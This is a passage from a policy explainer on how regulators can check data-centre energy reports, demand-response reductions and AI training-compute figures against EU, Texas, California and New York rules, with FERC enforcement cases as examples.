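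The July revision loosened the rule for the main figure. Certificates can come from any interconnected bidding zone, and their timing no longer matters. The stricter conditions still apply to a separate figure for the site's contribution to new generating capacity. Mondaq's *Data Centres* confirms that the adopted label includes the new-capacity percentages, subject to conditions on time, place and the age of the plant. The solar-powered site above could therefore show 100 per cent for the main figure on its label and at most 33 per cent for new capacity.

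A reader who looks only at the first line will be misled, which is presumably why Mereu (2026) is headlined *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. The power industry has reservations about strict matching. In *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), Eurelectric asks whether it is sensible to impose matching on one class of consumer. Eurelectric represents companies that sell guarantees of origin, and strict matching would make many of those certificates useless to data centres.

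The definition of clean energy, which cannot be determined by metering a data centre, also changed between the drafts. The March text counted only renewables. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* reports that in May Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to include nuclear energy and hydropower. The July text added separate figures for nuclear energy, as well as a "low-emission energy factor" that combines nuclear energy with renewables.

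### Who checks the reports?

Operators measure and report their own figures, either directly to the European database or through a national scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), the main text of the March draft, leaves verification to the member states, whose authorities can check who has reported and how good the reports are. The database also runs automatic checks for inconsistent entries. These would catch a site whose computing energy exceeds its total energy, but not one that overstates its computing energy by 0.8 per cent.

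Neither the 2024 regulation nor the March draft requires an independent audit. Operators can report whether a third party has certified their procedures. The Commission must consider adding certification or auditing when it reviews the scheme, which the adopted version requires by the end of 2028. Operators must keep a record of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years, which would help an auditor later work out what a figure measured. Legal 500 notes that operators cannot challenge a rating once the database has issued it, so an operator that finds a mistake in its data needs to correct it before August.

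Member states have from 15 May to 15 August to confirm that reporting is complete. If a state misses the deadline, last year's label stays valid until the new one is ready, or until 31 December at the latest. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek report, confirms that the adopted text keeps this rule. A site that has become less efficient can therefore keep its better grade for up to four and a half months, while a site that has improved has to wait for its new grade.

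The first round of data was incomplete because the 2024 regulation let operators omit many figures they could not collect for technical reasons. The exemption covered both total energy and computing energy, the two inputs to PUE. The European Commission published an analysis of that round in July 2025, and the March draft uses it to justify several changes. The draft drops the figures on data traffic, which parts of the industry had struggled to report, and tightens definitions to make the data more consistent. The Commission also used the first round, along with existing standards and laws, to set the class boundaries, so gaps in the data may have affected where the boundary between classes B and C fell.

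### What stays confidential

Article 12 calls for publication but exempts trade secrets. The 2024 regulation applies that exception broadly, treating every figure about an individual data centre as commercially confidential. The Commission sees all the data, each member state sees the data for its own territory, and the public sees totals and averages. National averages for a type or size of data centre are published only if the category contains at least three sites.

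The published averages weight each site's PUE by its total energy, so they can exceed the PUE of the sites taken together. Suppose one site uses 100 units of energy, 80 of them for computing, and another uses 20, 10 of them for computing. Together they use 120 units to deliver 90 to computing, a PUE of 1.33, but the weighted average of their PUEs is 1.38. Weighting by computing energy would give 1.33.

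The label will make some of this information public. It names the site and its operator, and shows the site's energy and water classes, energy sources and size category. As InfoCom points out, it does not show how much electricity the site uses. The largest size category starts at 10 MW, so a 12 MW site and a 1,000 MW site fall into the same category. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection do not have to report.

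Outsiders will therefore learn little from the labels about where large AI training could be happening. The Commission and the national authorities will know more, since they hold each site's installed capacity and annual energy use. But they cannot tell from an annual total whether a site trained at full power for ten weeks or ran inference steadily at a fifth of that power all year.

### Does a low PUE mean efficient computing?

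PUE does not measure what the computers accomplish, and improving the computers can make it worse.

Suppose the example site, with 81 MW of computing and 19 MW of overhead, installs servers that do the same work with half the energy. Some 8 MW of the overhead is fixed, and the rest falls in proportion to the computing load. The site now uses 40.5 MW for computing and 13.5 MW for overhead. Its electricity use has fallen by 46 per cent, but its PUE has risen from 1.23 to 1.33 and its grade has dropped from B to C. An operator could improve its PUE by leaving useless programs running.

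Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objects that the label does not address the efficiency of the computing equipment. One reply is that PUE covers what the building's operator controls. In a colocation site, customers choose the servers, and it would be odd to give the operator a lower rating for those choices. Cutting overhead also saves a lot of energy. The Commission calculates that lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 reduces its electricity use by 25 per cent, which is right if computing energy stays the same.

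The other reply is that useful computing has no agreed unit. A search result, a stored photograph and a step of AI training have little in common, and counting FLOP would reward wasted operations. Under the 2024 regulation, data centres report a measure of server capacity based on SERT, a standard benchmark. SERT tests processors, memory and storage, but not the GPUs that do most of the computing in an AI data centre. For now, PUE is a reasonable measure of a building's energy efficiency but a poor measure of a computing service's. The Commission must consider indicators for the energy performance of computing equipment when it reviews the scheme.

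Even as a measure of buildings, PUE depends on how much of a site's capacity is in use and on the local climate. If the example site had just opened and customers were using only 20 MW, its overhead would be about 10.7 MW and its PUE 1.54, which would earn an E rating. Marasco (2026), an executive at the data-centre company nLighten, argues in *EU Data centre labels and why transparency is just the start* for a different kind of certificate, so that ratings reflect the quality of the asset. Cooling also takes more energy in Seville than in Stockholm. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes this complaint about the adopted scheme in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026).

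To address the climate problem, the March label shows the site's cooling degree days, a measure of how much hot weather it had, beside a grade that isn't adjusted for them. It also shows the water grade, because a site can often save electricity by evaporating more water. Readers have to weigh these figures against one another, which a buyer who simply requires a B grade will not do.

### Germany and the United States

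Germany went beyond reporting before the EU did, by setting limits on PUE. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, as passed, applied to data centres of 300 kW or more. Sites opening from July 2026 had to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. Older sites had to reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. The act also required outside certification or validation of the energy or environmental management systems at sites of 1 MW or more. This gives a third party some role in checking, although certifying a management system is not the same as testing a meter. China also has minimum standards for new data centres, according to Mondaq.

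Under a fixed limit, whether a site complies can depend on where the meter is. In the earlier example, the PUE was 1.19 with the meter at the UPS input and 1.23 with the meter at its output. A new German site with those figures would meet the limit only if metered at the input.

The United States has relied more on surveys and estimates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023. It calculated the figure from equipment shipments and typical power draw, without meter readings from every site. The estimate is good enough for planning power stations, but it cannot be used to check whether a particular operator's declaration is true.

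Federal attempts to collect data directly have faced legal challenges. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued over the procedure rather than the quality of the miners' meters, arguing that the agency had no grounds to skip the usual public comment period. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received.

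State laws tend to require only partial reporting. California requires owners of most commercial buildings over 50,000 square feet to report their energy use each year, which gives a total for the building but no PUE. A 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking a new grid connection of 75 MW or more to disclose their backup generators and any similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. Disclosing those requests helps grid planners avoid counting the same proposed data centre twice.

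### Energy figures for AI models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption" in a technical file, and to give that file to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. Providers that follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 can use its form to record the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. For inference, they record the amount of computation instead of energy.

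The act's short phrase does not specify exactly what to measure. If a developer trained a model for ten weeks on the whole of the example site, the grid meter would record 168,000 MWh and the computing meter about 136,000 MWh. Either figure is defensible, and counting failed runs or early experiments could add more. The act lets the Commission prescribe a measurement method, and without one, two companies' figures may not be comparable.

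If a provider does not know the energy figure, the act allows it to estimate one from the computing resources used, for example by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed power per chip and by the site's PUE. This is reasonable for environmental statistics, but the estimate cannot be used to check the provider's reported GPU-hours. If the provider understated its GPU-hours by half, it would also understate its energy by half, and comparing the two figures would not reveal the understatement.

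An independent check would have to start from the data centre's own meters. The Commission holds annual readings for sites in the EU and, through the AI Office, can request models' energy figures. But the readings cover buildings and calendar years, while a training run may last ten weeks and use several sites, some outside Europe. To check a model's figure against the readings, the Commission would need to know which sites trained the model and on what dates, and neither the database nor the act's list of required documents includes that information.

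## When a data centre promises to cut its load, what proves that it did?

Grid operators pay some large customers to use less electricity when supply is short, which is called demand response. US federal rules define it as a reduction from a customer's "expected consumption". No meter can record that figure, so somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate is called the baseline.

### Calculating a baseline

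A common method compares a site's load during the event with its load on similar recent days. Suppose a grid operator asks a data centre to cut its load between 4 and 8 pm on a Thursday. On the last five working days without an event, the site averaged 196, 204, 199, 203 and 198 MW in those hours. The mean, 200 MW, is the baseline. If the meter reads 150 MW throughout the event, the site gets credit for a 50 MW reduction, or 200 MWh over the four hours. At $60 per MWh, that is worth $12,000.

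A good meter would be wrong by only a few tenths of a megawatt here. The baseline is much less certain, because the site's load varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 3.4 MW. That variation hardly matters for a 50 MW cut, but it would make a promised cut of 3 MW indistinguishable from an ordinary quiet day.

AI loads can also change abruptly. Suppose a training run that used 20 MW had finished that morning. Even without a cut, the site would have drawn only 180 MW during the event, so 20 MW of its credit would be for a job that had already ended. A same-day adjustment corrects for this by comparing the baseline with the meter reading shortly before the event. If the earlier days also averaged 200 MW between 1 and 3 pm, and the meter showed 180 MW in those hours on the Thursday, the grid operator lowers the baseline by 20 MW and credits 30 MW.

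The adjustment also gives operators a way to cheat. On an ordinary 200 MW day, a data centre that learned of the event at noon could run 20 MW of pointless computation until 4 pm and raise its credit from 50 to 70 MW. An honest operator that began winding down jobs at 1 pm, to be ready in time, would lose credit. Basing the adjustment on load measured before the notice goes out avoids both problems, but misses any genuine change in load between the notice and the event.

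### The New England paper mills

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, has pursued several companies over inflated baselines. Two were paper mills in Maine that took part in a programme run by ISO New England, the region's grid operator.

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the rules. A new customer's baseline was its average hourly draw from the grid between 7 am and 6 pm on its first five business days. An hour with missing data counted as zero, which was cautious because a lower baseline means a smaller credit. After that, the baseline was updated to reflect the customer's load, except on days when ISO New England had accepted the customer's offer to cut. This exception kept genuine cuts from lowering the baseline for later ones, but it also let a customer whose offers were accepted every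 day keep its first baseline indefinitely.

Rumford Paper's mill used a steady load of about 95 MW and usually generated nearly all of it on site. On its five baseline days in July 2007, managers turned the generator down. The mill's draw from the grid jumped to between 30 and 45 MW just before 7 am, stayed there until 6 pm, and then fell to between 5 and 10 MW. After the fifth day, the mill went back to running as usual and offered a reduction almost every working day at the minimum price of $50 per MWh. That was nearly always below the market price, so ISO New England accepted. Subtracting an ordinary draw of 8 MW from a baseline of 38 MW, for example, gave a reduction of 30 MW even though the mill had cut nothing.

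The extra electricity for the baseline days cost about $120,000. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day of supposed reductions, and a total of more than $3.3 million by February 2008.

FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the mill had misrepresented its typical load and its willingness and ability to reduce it. The meter itself was not the problem, but a second meter on the generator would have made the misrepresentation much easier to spot, because it would have shown generation falling while the mill's total consumption stayed the same.

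Richard Silkman, the energy consultant who devised the plan, contested the charges. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), he argued that a mill whose grid purchases changed from hour to hour had no "normal" baseline, and that no rule barred the mill from turning down its generator. He said ISO New England had seen the meter data and had told the mill to restore the July baseline after a generator failure in November. He also blamed the programme's design, because its fixed minimum price kept baselines from adjusting.

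FERC replied that the mill only had to run its plant as usual for five days. Instead, the mill had cut generation at a loss in exactly the hours used to set the baseline, and FERC could find no purpose other than to inflate that baseline. ISO New England had the readings but did not know why they were high, so its advice in November was not an endorsement. FERC also held that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule.

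This is convincing for Rumford, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the jumps at 7 am and 6 pm. A similar case would be harder to prove against an AI data centre, since its load can change by tens of megawatts whenever a large job starts or stops. Silkman was also partly right about the design. In February 2008 ISO New England raised the minimum price to $121 so that offers would fail more often and baselines would adjust. Rumford then stopped making offers.

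The other mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did the same thing on a smaller scale. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) says the mill, which used about 20 MW, cut its generation by 3 MW during the baseline hours. The replacement electricity cost about $10,000, and the mill received $379,016 from the programme.

Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty and to repay the $2.84 million it had received. Because Rumford was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, so Rumford paid only $200,000 of the penalty. Lincoln also went bankrupt, and FERC settled for bankruptcy claims of $5 million as a penalty and $379,016 as repayment, without knowing how much it would recover. Both mills admitted the facts but did not admit or deny fraud.

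Silkman and his firm, Competitive Energy Services, held out longer. Bangor Daily News' *Lincoln mill, energy consultant say court ruling strengthens fight against FERC penalties* (2014) reports that they and Lincoln saw support for their case in an appeals court ruling that FERC had overstepped its authority over demand response. The Supreme Court upheld that authority in 2016, and a federal court in Maine later rejected the argument that FERC had acted too late. Silkman and the firm settled in 2020. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists penalties of $600,000 for Silkman and $708,159 for the firm, which also had to repay $166,841. They had seven years to pay, according to Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020). No court decided whether the baseline scheme was fraud, and the settlement came 13 years after the five days in dispute.

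### Wasting power to raise a baseline

A more recent case is closer to what a data centre could do. Linde, an industrial gas company, runs a plant in Indiana that needs up to 330 MW. The grid operator, MISO, calculated baselines from days within the previous 45 on which MISO had not accepted an offer to cut load. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) says Linde worked out that seven days of high load would set its baseline for the next 38. Linde then planned its production around that cycle. From 2020 it also ran some equipment solely to use more electricity, and vented the resulting gases.

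The legal argument was simpler than in New England because FERC's staff could find a violation without establishing what Linde's normal load would have been. MISO's rules required a seller to respond when MISO accepted its offer, and Linde had kept to its planned schedule. Linde repaid $48.5 million and paid a $10.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying the violation.

A data centre could inflate its baseline by having its chips multiply random numbers. Suppose it adds 50 MW of this useless computation for seven days. At $60 per MWh, the electricity costs about $500,000. If the grid operator then accepts its offers to cut load around the clock for 38 days, the inflated baseline brings in about $2.7 million at the same price. The power meter would not show that the computation was useless, though job records might.

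### The rules in Texas

Texas has gone further than most places in regulating large computing loads. Its 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires the state's utility commission to set connection standards for new sites of more than 75 MW. The commission adopted the standards in September 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to reach their milestones for drawing power.

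Texas law relies partly on equipment to cut load in emergencies. Under Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026), utilities must have a protocol for curtailing large-load customers when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts, and must install any necessary equipment before connecting them. According to slides by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), the commission must also have ERCOT develop a new reliability service for large loads. If that service pays for reductions, it will need a way to measure them, which an emergency disconnection does not.

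*ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) describes several arrangements that ERCOT already has for flexible loads. They differ in how much ERCOT can see and control.

| Type of load | How ERCOT calls on it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable load resource | Direct dispatch, with readings sent in real time | Continuous |
| Non-controllable load resource | Electronic instruction, or a relay that trips when grid frequency falls | Depends on the service |
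| Emergency response service | Contract, used when immediate reserves fall below 3,000 MW | Within 10 or 30 minutes |
| Voluntary early curtailment load | Electronic instruction, when reserves fall below 3,100 MW and cannot recover within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes |

The last of these was still awaiting software in June 2026. For a controllable load, ERCOT can compare the real-time readings with the level it told the site to run at, so it doesn't have to estimate what the site would otherwise have used.

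ERCOT is also building a system to send curtailment instructions to large loads under Senate Bill 6. The first version will cover sites that share a connection with a power station. Later versions will add sites whose backup generators can cover at least half their demand. Butler gave June 2026 as the target for the first version, subject to approval of the market rules.

For sites that share a connection, the commission can make curtailment a condition of approval. Utility Dive describes a July 2026 case involving a 260 MW AI data centre, where two large loads shared a site with a wind farm. The commission decided that the second load could not stay online while the first was curtailed, because it would use power meant for the grid in an emergency. The cut therefore has to appear in the load of the whole site, so moving work between buildings would not count.

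The commission also approved rules that month requiring large computing loads to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. As Utility Dive explains, data centres often disconnect to protect their equipment when the voltage dips, and demand could drop by thousands of megawatts at once. On a meter, a 200 MW site that did this would look the same as one that had obeyed an order to curtail, so ERCOT's record of its instructions is needed to tell them apart.

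Fines may not be enough to make a data centre comply. By the rule of thumb used earlier, cutting 50 MW idles about 50,000 chips. If each earns $2 an hour, a four-hour event costs the operator $400,000 in lost revenue. Texas utility law generally caps administrative penalties at $25,000 per violation per day, so even the maximum fine would be cheaper than complying. Disconnection is a much stronger threat. At the time of the New England cases, FERC could already fine manipulators of federal markets up to $1 million per violation per day.

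### Federal rules

Outside Texas, the rules for large loads are unsettled. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for data centres and other large users, according to Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas. They had 60 days to respond. Utility Dive reports that FERC found most of the existing connection rules inadequate and told the operators to develop their own rules to suit regional needs. Methods for measuring a data centre's load reduction could therefore continue to differ between regions.

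### Trials of flexible AI data centres

AI data centres can cut their power use quickly by slowing chips or pausing jobs that can wait. Coskun (2025) reports a trial on a cluster of 256 GPUs in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. While running a representative mix of AI jobs, Emerald AI's software reduced the cluster's power use by 25 per cent for three hours during peak grid events and kept the jobs within their agreed service levels. NVIDIA, which took part, dates one event to 3 May 2025, a hot day with heavy use of air conditioning.

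A 25 per cent cut at the 200 MW site would be 50 MW, as in the earlier example. The far smaller Phoenix cluster, at about 1 kilowatt per chip including overhead, would have drawn roughly 0.26 MW and cut about 0.06 MW.

A later trial in London tested a wider range of requests. National Grid, the British network company involved, says the same software cut the load by about 30 per cent in under 40 seconds in simulated emergencies, and followed other requests for up to 10 hours. The software made the requested adjustment in every simulated event. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026) gives the largest cut as 40 per cent.

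These results are good evidence that the software can control power, but weaker evidence that a grid operator could measure reductions fairly in a market. The people running a trial know which jobs are scheduled and have little reason to inflate the baseline load. A commercial data centre operator does have a reason, because a higher baseline means a larger payment, and it knows its job schedule while the grid operator does not.

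### Promising a maximum instead

The parties can avoid the need for a baseline by agreeing on a fixed cap. Suppose the 200 MW data centre promises to draw no more than 150 MW whenever the grid operator calls. A reading of 150 MW then shows that it complied, within the meter's error, whatever it would otherwise have drawn. If it was going to draw only 140 MW anyway, it can comply without cutting its load. A grid operator worried about overloading a particular line may not mind, because it cares about the total load on that line.

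The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which large customers can connect if they let ERCOT curtail them when local transmission lines are congested. The reward is the connection itself, which is a bigger incentive than $12,000 for an evening's cut, and nobody has to work out a payment for each reduction.

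The cost depends mainly on how often the cap applies. If it applies for 100 hours a year, idling 50,000 chips at $2 an hour costs $10 million. A permanent cap would cost $876 million a year on the same assumptions. Both figures are probably too high, because slowing all the chips a little usually loses less work than switching some off. An operator facing a permanent cap would also buy fewer chips, which would lower the second figure. Still, a permanent cap limits computing even when the grid has spare power.

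Developers can also game a cap when they negotiate it. A developer that needs 150 MW could request 200 MW, then offer to accept a 150 MW cap in exchange for a faster connection. Requests are a poor guide to real demand. According to Butler, ERCOT was tracking requests for about 438,000 MW in May 2026, five times the highest demand its grid has ever had. The grid operator could ask for evidence such as equipment orders, or lower the cap if the site never uses its full allowance.

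Meeting a cap at the grid connection also doesn't prove that the data centre used less power. It could meet a 150 MW cap by running 50 MW of diesel generators, with every chip still working at full speed. A grid operator may accept that, but if an AI agreement required the site to shut down a quarter of its computing, the verifier would have to meter the generators as well.

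## What does a compute threshold count, and how is the count checked?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York give a developer extra duties if training its model took more than a set number of operations. They do not cap the computing that goes into a model. Each law sets this threshold as a power of ten, but developers and regulators still have to agree which operations to count.

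### The current thresholds

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those rules. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules, even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

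The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so presents systemic risk. The EU amended the act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the same threshold. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines.

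California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked specificity, and that a March 2026 amendment brought it into line with California's law.

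| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
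| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The first version of New York's law also had a price test. Apart from a separate rule for models trained on the outputs of larger ones, the New York State Senate's text covered a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the compute would have cost more than $100 million at average US cloud prices. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in practice, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million GPU-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 per GPU-hour but only $97 million at $1.40, so the law would no longer have covered the same training run if cloud prices had fallen that far.

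President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations before either state did. The threshold was lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order showed such reporting was administratively workable, although nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer wanted to mislead.

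### Two ways to estimate the total

The Commission lets developers choose their own method of estimating training compute, and describes two.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and on average the chips achieve 40 per cent of that, a share known as utilisation. The hardware-based method multiplies these figures:

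20,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The architecture-based method starts from the model instead. Suppose it has *N* = 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, and the developer trained it on *D* = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Then

6 × *N* × *D* = 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

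The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

The two results differ by about 4 per cent. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A report of 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> therefore allows for a true total between 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That whole range is above the EU threshold and below the American ones, so the error does not affect which thresholds are crossed. But if a developer reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the EU threshold, the true total might be 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it. The guidelines compare the estimate with the threshold and add no guard band. They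 also do not specify how confident the developer must be that the error is within 30 per cent, whereas the EU carbon market specifies 95 per cent.

Agreement between the two methods can be weak evidence that the count is right. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing 6*ND* by the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula gives 6*ND* again. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips.

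Even without a reliable figure for utilisation, the hardware limits how many operations a developer could have performed. At full speed, the 20,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. If the developer claimed to have used only a tenth of the tokens, and so reported 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the implied utilisation would be under 4 per cent. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to account for the remaining capacity.

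The 6*ND* formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>, six times the EU threshold. Counting only those in use gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a third of the threshold. The second figure is much closer to the work the chips did. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

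### Which operations count?

Chips often perform more operations than the training algorithm needs. To save memory, developers commonly discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they recalculate everything, each token takes about 8 operations per parameter instead of 6, and the chips in the example execute 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission lets developers leave out the recalculation, which brings the count back to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A counter on the chip would include it, so the verifier's count could be a third higher than the developer's without either making a mistake.

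New York's definition leaves open whether to count the operations an algorithm needs or the operations the chips execute. Suppose an algorithm needs 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the chips execute 1.07 × 10<sup>26</sup> because of recalculation. The model is above the state's threshold only if the executed operations count. The New York Department of Financial Services could settle this, because the amended act gives it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

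Low-precision arithmetic causes another dispute. Chips can typically perform operations on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The Commission counts every operation the same at any precision. If the chips in the example used 8-bit arithmetic at 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, with the same utilisation, 90 days of training would come to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer who put the 16-bit speed into the formula would report half that.

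Counting all operations equally keeps the 6*ND* formula valid for any number format, but it gives a low-precision operation the same weight as a high-precision one. US export controls on AI chips use a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

The American laws also count integer operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. A developer that managed to train mostly with integer operations could argue that its EU count was very low. The Commission would then probably have to rely on its separate power to designate the model as presenting systemic risk.

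### Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Training a model involves more than one long run, and the AI Act counts the cumulative computing used in training. The Commission's general rule is to include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Training runs that adjust the model's parameters | Tests that do not improve the model |
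| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from |
| | Training separate models that score this one's answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. If the example model generates 10<sup>13</sup> tokens and the developer keeps only the best tenth, the count still includes every token generated, which adds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer could remove those operations from its count by publishing the data. The Commission makes this exception because published synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other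 public data.

The exception for larger models could matter more. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can give the small model much of the larger one's ability. Suppose the small model has 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> parameters and trains on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, of which the larger example model wrote 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Training takes 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and writing the larger model's tokens takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total, 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, is half the EU threshold, because the 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that trained the larger model do not count.

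The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million (the figure is from Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*). The final version dropped this provision.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model being trained. Suppose the example model generates 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens in its attempts and the developer trains it on 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> of them. Generating the attempts takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the training takes 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, raising the model's total from 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

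The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in the count, so the model would become a "frontier model" at this stage. If the attempts did not count, the total would be only 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission's list does not name reinforcement learning, but its general rule seems to cover the attempts. Developers who use the hardware-based method also need separate utilisation figures for generating text and for training, because generating text usually uses a smaller share of a chip's peak speed.

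In the EU, all of the original developer's later work on a model adds to the same total. But another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the example. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the model is one with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or one-sixth of the limit in the example.

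New York's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that uses 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to fine-tune someone else's frontier model would apparently not qualify.

### When must the developer report?

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that it will. The example cluster performs 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so it passes the threshold after about 14 days. If the duty arose only at that point, the Commission might not hear about the model until four weeks into training.

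Developers have to plan the main training run and reserve chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the run begins. A developer planning a run of 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations already knows that it will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, in case later training pushes it over. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

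New York requires developers to report less. Under the act as amended in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer qualifies when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, but its report on the model is not due until release. The report must give the model's languages and intended uses but need not state its training compute. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement covering ownership and contacts. The state office that receives the statement can request more information, which could include a compute figure.

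### Who checks the figure?

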